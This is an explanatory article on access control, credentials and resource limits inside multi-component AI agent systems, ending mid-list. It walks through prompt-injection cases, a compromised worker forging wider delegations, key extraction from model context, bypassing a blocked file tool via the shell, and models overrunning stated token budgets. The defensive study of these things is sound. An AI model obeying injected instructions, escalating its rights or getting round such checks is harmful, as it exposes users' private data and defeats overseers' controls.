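# Internal access control and resource limits for modular AI systems

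## What do internal access control and resource limits check?

Developers now build many AI systems out of parts that call one another. One language model plans the work, other models carry out pieces of it, and ordinary programs fetch web pages, run code or store notes between sessions. A component is any part of such a system that other parts can call. Internal access control checks which component is making each call and whether the rules allow the request. Resource limits cap how much memory, processor time and tokens each component uses. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers bill by the token.

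Access control and resource limits, along with most of their vocabulary, come from the time-sharing computers of the 1960s and 1970s, when people who had no particular reason to trust each other first ran programs on the same machine. The newer difficulty is that the program may be a language model, whose next action depends on whatever text it has just read.

### One request through a research assistant

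A small, hypothetical research assistant with an ordinary design has four parts. The planner is a language model that receives the user's question and plans the steps. The search worker, also a language model, queries the web and summarizes the results. The code runner executes short programs. The memory store keeps notes and files from earlier sessions, some of them private.

The user asks how the price of grid batteries has changed since 2015, and wants a chart. The planner reads its earlier notes on batteries from the memory store, then passes the question to the search worker, which fetches a dozen pages and returns a table of prices. The planner writes a plotting program and sends it, with the table, to the code runner. Back comes an image. The planner saves a note for next time and answers the user. That makes five places where a check could stand:

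| Call | Who is calling? | What may it do? | How much may it use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner reads the memory store | The planner, working for this user | Read the battery notes, but no private files | Amount of text returned |
| Planner calls the search worker | The planner | Start a search on this question | Tokens, number of workers started |
| Search worker fetches pages | The search worker | Read public pages, but send no user data | Pages fetched, tokens read |
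| Planner calls the code runner | The planner | Run a program on this table, with no network access | Processor time, memory |
| Planner writes to the memory store | The planner | Add a note, but change no old ones | Storage |

### Identity, rights and quantity

A system can get one of the three questions in the table right while neglecting the others. Authentication establishes who is calling, authorization determines what the caller may do, and a quota limits how much the caller may use. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authentication and authorization in much the same way.

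A memory store should refuse a search worker's request to delete a note if the worker has no right to delete anything, even when the store has verified that the request came from that worker. Permissions and resource limits are also separate checks. A planner may have the right to start a search but no tokens left to run it, and unused quota would not give it that right. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents may do, makes this distinction explicit. Its budget check limits how much otherwise permitted work may run, but "does not authorize that work".

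Quotas are a security measure because they guard against what Saltzer and Schroeder called unauthorized denial of use, where an intruder prevents a legitimate user from getting at information without necessarily reading or changing any of it. They listed it alongside the unauthorized release and unauthorized modification of information, and their examples included crashing the system and disrupting its scheduling. A code runner that fills the machine's memory similarly denies the planner use of the machine, even if it never opens a file it should not.

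### Access lists and capabilities

A system has to record who may do what. The usual picture is a matrix with a row for each caller and a column for each resource. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, includes one with entries such as "read" and "execute". In the research assistant's matrix, the planner's cell for the battery notes would hold "read, add", and the search worker's cell for the private files would be empty.

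Designers can store this matrix by column, as an access list for each resource that names the callers allowed to use it, or by row, as a set of capabilities held by each caller. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter is authorized to access the object named in it. Today the ticket is often a capability token, which is data that software signs so that any change can be detected.

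Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access lists and capabilities are more than two ways of recording the same information, because the access matrix shows permissions at one moment and real systems change. An access list has to name its callers, so someone must keep the names current. That is manageable for a company's staff but awkward for an assistant that starts six search workers for one question and discards them a minute later. Miller and colleagues observe that access-list systems in practice avoid this problem by grouping all of a user's programs under the user's account. With capabilities, the planner can give a new worker the rights it needs without anyone editing a list at the resource. However, the components then hold the credentials, and a designer has to worry about where those credentials are passed.

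The two schemes also differ in what a caller must present. Under an access list, the caller names a resource and the system looks up whether that caller may have it. The caller never indicates which of its rights it means to use. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Opening a file in Unix works this way. This is convenient and usually harmless, but it fails when one program works for two parties.

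### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts the standard example, which took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold many customers time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. Its engineers wanted statistics on which language features customers used, so they had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory, including BILL, which held the company's billing records.

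Customers could also request a debugging report from the compiler and name the file to receive it. One customer learned of the name BILL and supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the license, and allowed the request, so the debugging report overwrote the billing records.

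The customer had no right to write to BILL, but no rule was broken, because the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license from Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. A program in this position is called a confused deputy.

Hardy also considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but SYSX did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to it. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed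 more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT, and the customer would pass it a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. A customer without a capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler. This removes the particular confusion Hardy described, but Miller and colleagues caution that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still be fooled.

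The research assistant can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the search worker's summary suggests a file name for the results, and the planner has a standing right to write anywhere in the memory store. Whoever influenced the summary can then get the planner to write to files that they could not write to themselves.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The compiler needed to write to one file but had permission to write to a whole directory. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to examine after a privilege is misused.

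The word "job" in that sentence is hard to apply to AI systems because the job changes with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent whose user wants a comment posted on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that page and write in its comment box, and needs no other access to the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of rights, which no developer could have specified in advance. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the agent into a persistent part, which keeps the user's profile, and a temporary part, which is created for a single task and then discarded. The temporary part receives only the data that a filter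 selects as necessary for the task. The filter checks every request for data, even if earlier ones were approved, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation.

Something has to do the checking, and Anderson's report set the terms for it. A reference monitor compares every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs with a list of what is authorized. Anderson required three properties of the mechanism that implements it:

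- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the mechanism can switch off its own restrictions.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works.

These requirements are hard to meet. Anderson applied them to a Honeywell computer of the time, whose hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. The hardware check was not always in force, because programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement suspended. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

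In the research assistant, the natural candidate is a gateway, a single program through which all model and tool calls pass. The planner must not be able to edit the gateway's rules, and the code runner must not be able to reach the memory store except through the gateway. The gateway's code must also stay short enough for an engineer to read in full.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the checks to hold. It includes the monitor, the signing keys, the underlying operating system and the policy, meaning the rules themselves. Like most current proposals, *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, trusts the service that issues credentials and the points that check them, and assumes that an attacker may fully control the output of every agent's model. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) make much the same assumptions in *AGENTCAP*, a design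 that issues a short-lived capability token for each approved tool call. They concede that their system cannot compensate for an overly permissive policy.

A designer could instead use a language model as the monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this weakens the guarantee, because a monitor that refuses 99% of unauthorized requests still lets 1% through, and an attacker can search for requests that succeed.

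### Why a check at the outer edge is not enough

Much of this internal checking is needed because verifying users when they enter a system doesn't stop a malicious user who has legitimate access. Anderson raised this objection to the Air Force's approach of 1972, which was roughly to put a barrier around the computer and require a security clearance for everyone inside it.

A model that reads the web can end up in the same position without a malicious user. Suppose a page on battery prices contains a sentence instructing AI systems to include the user's private files in their next search. Text planted for this purpose is called a prompt injection. The check at the outer edge correctly admitted a genuine user, and the search worker was entitled to read the public page. If the search worker follows the sentence, its next call comes from a known component inside the system. Kabbinamakki Suresh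 and Gao note that the injection need not bypass any authorization check, because it redirects an agent that already holds authority. Their remedy starts from the rule that "communication therefore does not imply authority". The search worker may send the planner any text, but access to the private files still depends on the credentials of the component that requests them.

Loops expose the same gap without an attacker. The search worker finds no price for 2019 and returns a recommendation to search again, the planner starts another search, and the exchange repeats through the night. Every call comes from a genuine caller with a valid right to make it, and only one request from one user crossed the system's outer edge. Only a running count across the internal calls will catch the loop.

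Dividing a system into components does not by itself divide its authority. *AuthorityLens* (2026) found that the coding agent Codex could bring about essentially the same outcomes in its full-access mode as in its modes that require approval, but it could bring about 100% of them alone with full access, compared with 53% in the approval modes. When an agent starts other agents, they can also have the same authority as it does, which adds components without separating authority further.

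In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart of each in current agents. They judged that 11 had carried over intact and 65 were missing, including all six that concern resource accounting. The defences they found were mostly at the boundary, chiefly sandboxes around the whole agent and reviews of the extensions it loads. Most of these verdicts rest on documentation and design. The team tested only 25 of the mechanisms by experiment, which changed two verdicts, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the shortage of internal protections is clear. A sandbox is still worth having because it keeps the code runner away from the rest of the machine, but it does not separate the planner, search worker, code runner and memory store from one another.

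### Asking for a limit and enforcing it

The easiest way to limit a component that is a language model is to write the limit into its prompt, such as "stay in this folder" or "use no more than 2,000 tokens". Li and colleagues found that such instructions meet none of Anderson's three properties. The model may fail to follow the instruction, text from a web page can override it because both arrive in the same input, and its effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect well enough to verify. To enforce a limit, a program outside the model must count usage or compare the request with what is allowed, and block calls that break the limit. The program protects only the paths it covers. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, a file write that the file tool refused could still be made through the command line.

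In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) compared stating a token budget with enforcing one. They had a language model repair 136 short faulty programs, four times each under every condition, with a budget of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. In one condition, the prompt stated the budget but nothing enforced it. In another, the prompt did not mention the budget, but a controller outside the model kept a running total of tokens and blocked any call that might exceed the budget.

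| Condition | Tokens per run | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 10,088 | 73.5% |
| Budget stated, not enforced | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| Budget enforced, not stated | 630 | 53.5% |

When the prompt only stated the budget, the model used six times the allowance on average. A quarter of the runs without a budget continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, as did 121 of the 544 runs with a stated budget. These runs used most of the tokens in both conditions. Enforcing the budget cut them off, but it also cut off some runs that would have succeeded, so the repair rate fell by 20 percentage points. The model was a fairly small open one and the tasks were short, so a stronger model might keep to a stated budget better, but the controller's cap would hold for either.

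## How does a component prove that it may make a call?

A gateway cannot tell from a request's text who sent it. The search worker can write "this is the planner, and the user has approved", perhaps only because it read that sentence on a web page. Callers therefore have to present proof that they cannot produce just by generating text, and current proposals mostly rely on digital signatures.

An issuer of signed credentials keeps a private key secret and shares a linked public key freely. A signing program computes a short string, the signature, from the private key and the text of a credential. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. Nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature for a different text without the private key, so if the search worker changes "read" to "write" in its credential, the check fails.

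Suppose the user's system gives the planner a credential for the memory store. The signed text would contain at least these entries:

| Entry | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The planner | The store could not tell whose credential it was |
| Scope | Read the battery notes | The planner could read the private files too |
| Intended recipient | The memory store | A service that received the credential could present it to other services that trust the same issuer |
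| Expiry | 30 minutes after issue | A copy that turned up in a log next year would still work |

A credential's signature shows that the user's system issued it, but neither the signature nor the holder's name shows that the caller presenting it is the planner. A credential that works for whoever presents it is called a bearer token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a further proof that the service can demand to tie a credential to its holder. The memory store sends the caller a random string, the caller signs it with its own private key, and the store checks the signature against the planner's public key.

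### Narrowing a credential without asking the issuer

The format of the credential determines whether the planner can pass a small part of its rights to the search worker by itself. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) compares the main formats while arguing for a new protocol built on one of them.

The simplest case is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a list of entries under one signature. The planner cannot remove a right before passing the token on, because that would invalidate the signature. It could sign a narrower token with its own key, but the memory store trusts the user's system, and nothing in a plain JWT connects the planner's signature to that system's.

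OAuth, the framework behind buttons that let one application see your calendar in another, puts a server in charge of issuing tokens. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which AI applications call outside tools and data sources, uses a version called OAuth 2.1. In MCP the calling program is the client and the program offering the tools is the server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a first call goes roughly as follows:

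1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points the client to its authorization server.
2. The client opens a browser window, where the user approves the rights requested.
3. The authorization server returns a code, and the client exchanges it for an access token intended for that one MCP server.
4. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

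A client must return to the authorization server for a token with fewer or more rights. If a call needs rights that the client's token lacks, the MCP server rejects the call and lists the rights it requires. The client should then request a new token covering those rights and everything it requested before. This saves the user from approving the same things twice, but it also tends to expand the client's rights over a long session, which works against least privilege.

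The holder of a macaroon, a format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, can narrow its permissions itself. Macaroons use a keyed hash, a function *H* that turns a secret and a text into a short tag and is infeasible to reverse. The issuer has a root secret *k* and computes a first tag, *t*₀ = *H*(*k*, identifier). To add the restriction *c*₁, say "read only", the planner computes *t*₁ = *H*(*t*₀, *c*₁) and passes *t*₁ to the search worker without *t*₀. The search worker can add restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove *c*₁ without *t*₀. The memory store repeats the calculation from *k* and compares its final tag with the one it received.

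That last step is a weakness because every component that verifies macaroons from this issuer needs *k*, and any component with *k* can create a macaroon with any rights. If the memory store and the code runner share one root secret, an attacker who takes over the memory store can forge credentials for the code runner.

Biscuit tokens also let the holder narrow a token's rights, but they use signatures instead of a shared secret. Each token is a series of signed blocks. A holder can append a block that adds restrictions but cannot change or remove earlier blocks, and anyone with the public key can verify the series. Holders write the restrictions in Datalog, a small logic language that can express conditions such as "the tool is search or browse, and the time is before noon".

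| Format | Who can verify it? | Who can forge it? | Can a holder narrow it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWT signed with a private key | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Whoever has the issuer's private key | No |
| OAuth 2.1 token in MCP | The MCP server it is intended for | Whoever controls the authorization server | No |
| Macaroon | Anyone with the root secret | Every verifier | Yes |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the root public key | Whoever has the root private key | Yes |

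Biscuit does best on these three points, but Bucci, Caballero and colleagues expect different formats to suit different systems (*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation). A service that handles many thousands of requests per second may work better with random strings that it looks up in a table, since checking a long series of signatures takes more computation. Signed certificates suit systems with patchy connections, because a holder can delegate while offline.

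### The Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit is only a token format. It does not tell a verifier where to find an agent's public key, or where in a request to look for the token. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, adds both, along with a record of how the work turned out. A token in its full form is a chain with three kinds of block:

- The system of the person or organization that starts the work signs the **authority block**. It sets out the rights granted, the expiry, the greatest number of delegations allowed (three by default) and a spending ceiling, which the verifier does not count against actual spending.
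- An agent that passes work on signs a **delegation block** with its own key. The block names both parties, narrows the rights and gives a reason for the delegation, which may not be blank.
- The agent that did the work can sign a **completion block** at the end, with a hash of the result and the cost.

AIP also has a compact form for single calls, which is an ordinary JWT with some added entries.

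Long-running agents publish their public keys at a web address under their owner's domain. This would be inconvenient for a search worker that exists for a minute, so the planner can generate a new key pair for it, use the public key as the worker's name, and give it a delegation that lasts a few minutes, all without anyone registering anything.

A component that receives a call with an AIP token looks up the public key of whoever signed the authority block and verifies every signature in the chain. It then checks that the token has not expired, that the chain is no longer than allowed, that each delegation has a stated reason, and that the rights cover the requested tool. All of this happens locally and took less than a millisecond in Prakash's benchmarks.

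Completion blocks deserve less trust than the other two. By default, the agent that did the work signs its own account of it, so the signature proves who made the claim but not that the claim is true. The delegating agent or an outside checker can add a second signature, but AIP does not require one.

### Three delegations in the research assistant

In the battery-price request, the user's system grants the planner the right to read and the right to run code. The planner passes only the right to read to the search worker. Suppose the search worker, after reading a hostile page, starts a helper and tries to give it rights that the worker itself doesn't have.

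| Block | Signed by | Given to | Rights | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, authority | User's system | Planner | Read, run code | |
| 1, delegation | Planner | Search worker | Read | Find battery prices since 2015 |
| 2, delegation | Search worker | Helper | Read, run code | Check the price table |

Before it starts the helper, the search worker tries to run a program itself. It calls the code runner and presents blocks 0 and 1. Both signatures are valid, the token is fresh and the chain is short enough, so the code runner then checks the rights. Block 0 allows running code but block 1 does not, and every block in the chain must grant a right for the caller to have it. The code runner refuses the call with an error for insufficient scope.

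Next, the search worker writes block 2. It has its own key, so it can put a valid signature on anything. The helper could check the chain when it arrives, but Bucci and colleagues regard that as a way of saving time, since the component that guards the resource makes the decision. When the helper presents the chain to the code runner, the code runner compares block 2 with block 1, finds a right that the search worker never had, and rejects the token. The memory store would reject it too, even for a harmless read, because under AIP's rules a block that widens any right makes the chain invalid.

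This protection is only partly cryptographic, although Prakash calls it cryptographic rather than a policy applied at runtime. The signatures prevent the search worker from editing or removing block 1, but the comparison between blocks is ordinary program logic, and AIP relies on the verifier to run it. A code runner that checked the signatures but skipped the comparison would run the helper's program.

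The planner also retains the right to run code. If the search worker returns a program along with its price table and the planner runs it, the code runner receives a valid call from the planner, and the confused deputy problem recurs. A delegation chain limits which calls the search worker can make, but not what the planner does after reading the worker's text.

### Six hundred attack attempts

Prakash tested AIP with six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times, and compared it with plain JWTs and with no authentication. The system without authentication rejected none of the attacks.

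| Attack | Rejected by AIP | Rejected by plain JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool outside the granted rights | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Using an expired token | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Presenting a token signed with an unrelated key | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Changing a character in the token | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Delegating more often than allowed | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Delegating without a stated reason | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

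The 600 tests amount to little more than six test cases, because a verifier that correctly rejects an expired token once will do so the other 99 times. The two rows in which the JWT failed involve rules that AIP introduced. A plain JWT has no delegation limit to exceed and no field for a reason, and AIP itself would accept an uninformative reason such as "work". A separate set of 100 tests is closer to the helper's case. In each, a delegation would have added tools, raised the budget or extended the expiry, and Prakash's Python and Rust implementations both rejected every one.

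The results show that the code follows AIP's rules, but the attacks were scripted, and no language model looked for a way around those rules. Prakash's threat model excludes agents that use permitted tools for harmful ends or collude within their permissions. Prakash also acknowledges that someone who captures a valid token can replay it until it expires, unless the connection prevents this. The comparison did not include a real OAuth deployment, which most developers would use instead of AIP.

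Bucci and colleagues would also dispute AIP's limit on re-delegation. They argue that such limits make systems less secure, because a component that may not delegate can easily share its own secret with the helper or forward the helper's requests as its own. Either way, the record no longer shows the helper, and sharing the secret usually gives the helper more rights than it needs. They would let the planner state a preference against re-delegation without enforcing it. AIP's limit is still useful against accidents, such as helpers that keep starting further helpers, but it does little to stop a component that relays calls.

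### Taking a credential back

If the user cancels the battery request after two minutes, a 30-minute credential stays valid for another 28. A memory store that checks credentials offline cannot detect the cancellation.

One remedy is to keep credential lifetimes short. AIP recommends less than an hour and otherwise leaves revocation to a later version. An agent's published identity document may point to a list of revoked credentials, but neither of Prakash's implementations enforces a check against it. Short lifetimes are awkward for agents that keep working long after the user has gone. For these agents, the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, points to refresh tokens, which let a client get new access tokens without involving the user again.

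The alternative is to check with a status service at each call that the credential is still valid. Subramanian and Sengupta think the extra network step is usually worth it. In their example, a coordinating agent plans a holiday with a budget of $5,000 and lets a flight agent hold seats worth up to $1,500. Once the user approves the plan, the coordinator revokes the right to hold seats and issues a new right to pay for them. The user can stop everything by revoking the coordinator's credential, because a booking service that checks each credential up the chain will find the revoked one. This design is only a proposal, and it makes the status service part of the trusted base. If that service is down, every other service must either refuse valid calls or accept calls made with revoked credentials.

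Designers can combine expiry dates with a revocation list. Bucci and colleagues note that a service needs to list a revoked credential only until it would have expired, so expiry dates keep the list short. A system might reasonably rely on expiry alone for reading battery notes and require a status check before spending money.

Each component must have its own credential so that the user can revoke its access without disturbing the others. If the planner shared its token with the search worker, the user could not cut off the worker without cutting off the planner, and the logs would record the worker's calls as the planner's. Bucci and colleagues call this "impersonation". They use "delegation" only for rights that the grantor can revoke separately and trace to the person or program using them.

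Sometimes nobody thinks to revoke a credential that should be revoked. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the example of an agent certified to write and test code that later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its certificate remains valid, although the agent can now do much more than the issuer considered. Zhou proposes including a hash of the agent's complete list of tools in the certificate. At each request, the verifier hashes the current list and refuses access if the two hashes differ. If they match, it checks the agent's other limits and whether the certificate has been revoked. The hash covers the code of open-source tools but only the public description of closed ones, so a closed tool will still pass if its maker changes its behaviour without changing the description.

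### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

Every scheme so far depends on the holder keeping a key or token secret, and Bucci and colleagues doubt that language models can do this. A model may reveal anything in its context, the text it is currently working from, by repeating it in an answer or copying it into a tool call. A cleverly worded request may be enough to extract a key. The obvious response is to keep secrets in an ordinary program and never show them to the model. An AIP deployment would also need to do this, since each delegating agent signs with a private key.

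Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) build such a program, called a broker, in *CapSeal*. The agent registers with the broker and requests permission for a particular kind of action, such as sending a certain form of request to one address of one web service. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle, which refers to the permission and contains no secret. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the request's destination, size and structure. It then adds the real key, sends the request, and removes any credentials from the reply before the agent sees it. For commands on remote machines, the broker confirms that it has reached the right machine, then logs in and runs the command itself from an approved template.

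A stolen handle should not work from another process. The broker gets the identity of the connecting process from the operating system, and each use of a handle requires a fresh random value and a higher sequence number than the last. The broker can also revoke its own handles immediately because it stores their status itself.

Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal against two baseline systems in which the agent had direct access to the secrets. Prompts that asked for the key to a web service succeeded in every trial with both baselines and in none with CapSeal. In the other security tests, no system leaked a login key for a remote machine or let the agent use a credential on a forbidden target, so the experiment gives no evidence that CapSeal's restrictions on use prevented any misuse. The result on leaks is convincing mainly because CapSeal never gives the model the key, so the model cannot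 reveal it.

The component can still ask the broker for any action the policy permits, including one suggested by a hostile web page. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a similar "credential wallet" that runs as a separate process. It gives the same message for every refusal so that an attacker cannot work out its rules by trial and error. Alan Karp, who edits the Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft, goes furthest. In the extreme version of his proposal, an agent has no secrets and can reach other agents and services only through a conventional program that can block the request.

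### Standards in late 2026

MCP's first version had no authorization rules. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) shows that they were added in March 2025, and by Dhamsania's count in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026), they have become stricter with nearly every revision. Under the July 2026 rules, an MCP server that uses authorization must check that each token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. The same revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) forbids clients from using one authorization server's credentials with another. Authorization is still optional, and servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange plain text streams with the client should instead take credentials from their environment. The rules cover only the connection between one client and one server. Prakash points out that a search server can verify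 the worker that calls it but gets no record of the planner and user behind that worker.

Companies can also use an extension for central management, which became stable in June 2026. According to Carleton's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), it lets an organization decide which MCP servers its staff can reach, so employees log in once instead of approving each connection. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are adopting it.

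It is harder to say how many servers follow the rules. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* tracks 39 public servers, including those of Airtable and Atlassian, against 23 of the July requirements. By early November 2026, it had observations for 611 of the 897 combinations of server and requirement. The two sources do not show a trend, because one is a mass scan and the other covers a few dozen selected services.

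Delegation between agents has no settled standard. Most of the work is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols and lets anyone submit a draft. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reviews the main proposals. An IETF working group has taken on the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), which describes how existing identity technologies could work together for agents. When Prakash surveyed an early version in the spring, its authorization section read "TODO Security". Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. Dick Hardt's now contributes to work at another standards body, the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth.

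*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, addresses a narrower problem. A company that hosts agents would sign a statement naming each one. An outside service that had agreed once to trust that company would then issue tokens to its agents, without an administrator setting up each one. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, and it doesn't cover agents that act on behalf of a user, as the research assistant does. The OAuth working group held a series of meetings on related questions in September, but Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal there does not make it a standard. NIST, the US standards institute, has also started a series on agent identity, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) is the second part.

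Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by an agent's identity. Flanagan reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that participants at the IETF's November meeting discussed how OAuth has blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Six search workers running the same program have one identity if we identify the software, but six if we identify the running copies. Neither meaning helps much with assigning blame. Bucci and colleagues observe that a worker that lasted a few seconds cannot be held responsible for anything, so somebody has to trace its actions to the person or company behind it.

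Better tracing reveals more about the user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs to know all that, but services that exchange enough information to trust the agent could piece it together. AIP adds to the problem by requiring a reason for every delegation and letting each service that verifies the token read it. Zhou suggests a type of signature that lets an agent prove single facts from its certificate, such as its permission to use a certain tool, without revealing the rest.

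## Who decides what a component may do?

A genuine credential can still grant too much. If the user's system lets the planner write anywhere in the memory store, the planner can overwrite private files and every signature will still verify. People can write fixed rules in advance for what each component may do, a program can derive rules from each user's request, or a language model can judge each call as a component makes it. Most recent systems combine these methods, so it matters which one overrides the others.

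### Why a request leaves the rights open

Least privilege depends on the task, but a user's request in ordinary language leaves most of the necessary permissions unspecified. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit, whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket, or who may see the user's identity documents. An agent must fill some of these gaps to be useful. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that an agent should infer helpful steps but not invent new authority, though it concedes that the distinction is difficult when the user's intent is ambiguous.

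Some of the missing information doesn't exist yet when the user makes the request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent has to open the email to learn that it should summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. The email's text legitimately expands what the agent needs to do, and a hostile email would try to expand it in the same way.

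Even when a request is clear, permissions must be decided at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the arguments, how much of the result the model may read, and what any sub-agent receives. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that a request requires, but acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance.

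### Rules that people write in advance

Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAgent, avoids the problem by not trying to work out what each request needs. It uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that the agents cannot change. Writing a rule for every pair of tools would be impractical, so the administrator labels the tools and writes rules about the labels. A tool's labels record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy and whether it is private. During a request, SEAgent maintains a graph of how information flows between users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for forbidden patterns.

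One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered external content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. In the research assistant, information flows from web pages through the search worker and the planner to the code runner. If the administrator labels the code runner moderately sensitive, the rule blocks the plotting program needed for the user's chart. Labeling it low allows that program, but also allows one that resulted from a hostile page. The rule cannot distinguish the two programs because it depends only on where information has been.

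SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, which makes a wrong label dangerous. In the experiments, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. When a rule requires SEAgent to ask the user, the user can permanently allow the same pattern, which adds an exception to the rules.

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that the agent reads. The attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, was 39.1% for an unprotected agent and zero with SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured task completion on other benchmarks, so this result does not show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the rules would have blocked. On API-Bank, a set of 214 tool-use tasks, SEAgent wrongly refused none of the tasks that involved one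 or two tools and 5.1% of those that involved more. Its tool-call accuracy ranged from eight percentage points below the unprotected agent's to four above.

Both wrong refusals happened when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these refusals, but anyone can edit Wikipedia.

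### Rules for a memory store

A memory store needs rules that last longer than a single request. *MEMOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes MemOS, a system that manages a language model's memories roughly as an operating system manages files. Each memory is stored with metadata such as its origin and version. MemOS checks permissions at several levels and logs operations for later audit. It can also restrict a memory to one running copy of an agent and let it expire when the task ends.

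In the research assistant, the price table could be a unit that only this planner can read and that expires once the user has the chart. The planner's note for next time would have to last longer. If a hostile sentence from a web page gets into that note, permission checks won't stop the planner from reading it next week, because the planner is allowed to read its own note.

SEAgent's memory component tags each entry as coming from the user or from a tool. When a model selects old entries for a new request, SEAgent restores the links to their sources, so a note based on a web page still counts as web content and is subject to the same rules. MemOS stores the kind of metadata this would require, but its headline results measure how well models recall long conversations, not whether it blocks forbidden reads.

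### Rules that a program derives from the request

Progent takes the opposite approach to SEAgent and blocks every call that no rule allows. Because a list of allowed calls broad enough for all tasks would stop very few attacks, a language model writes a new list for each request:

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the model turns the user's request and the list of tools into rules. One might allow the email search tool only when the sender is Alice.
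2. After a tool call, the model decides whether the rules might need an update. It does not see the call's result at this point, so a hostile result cannot influence the decision.
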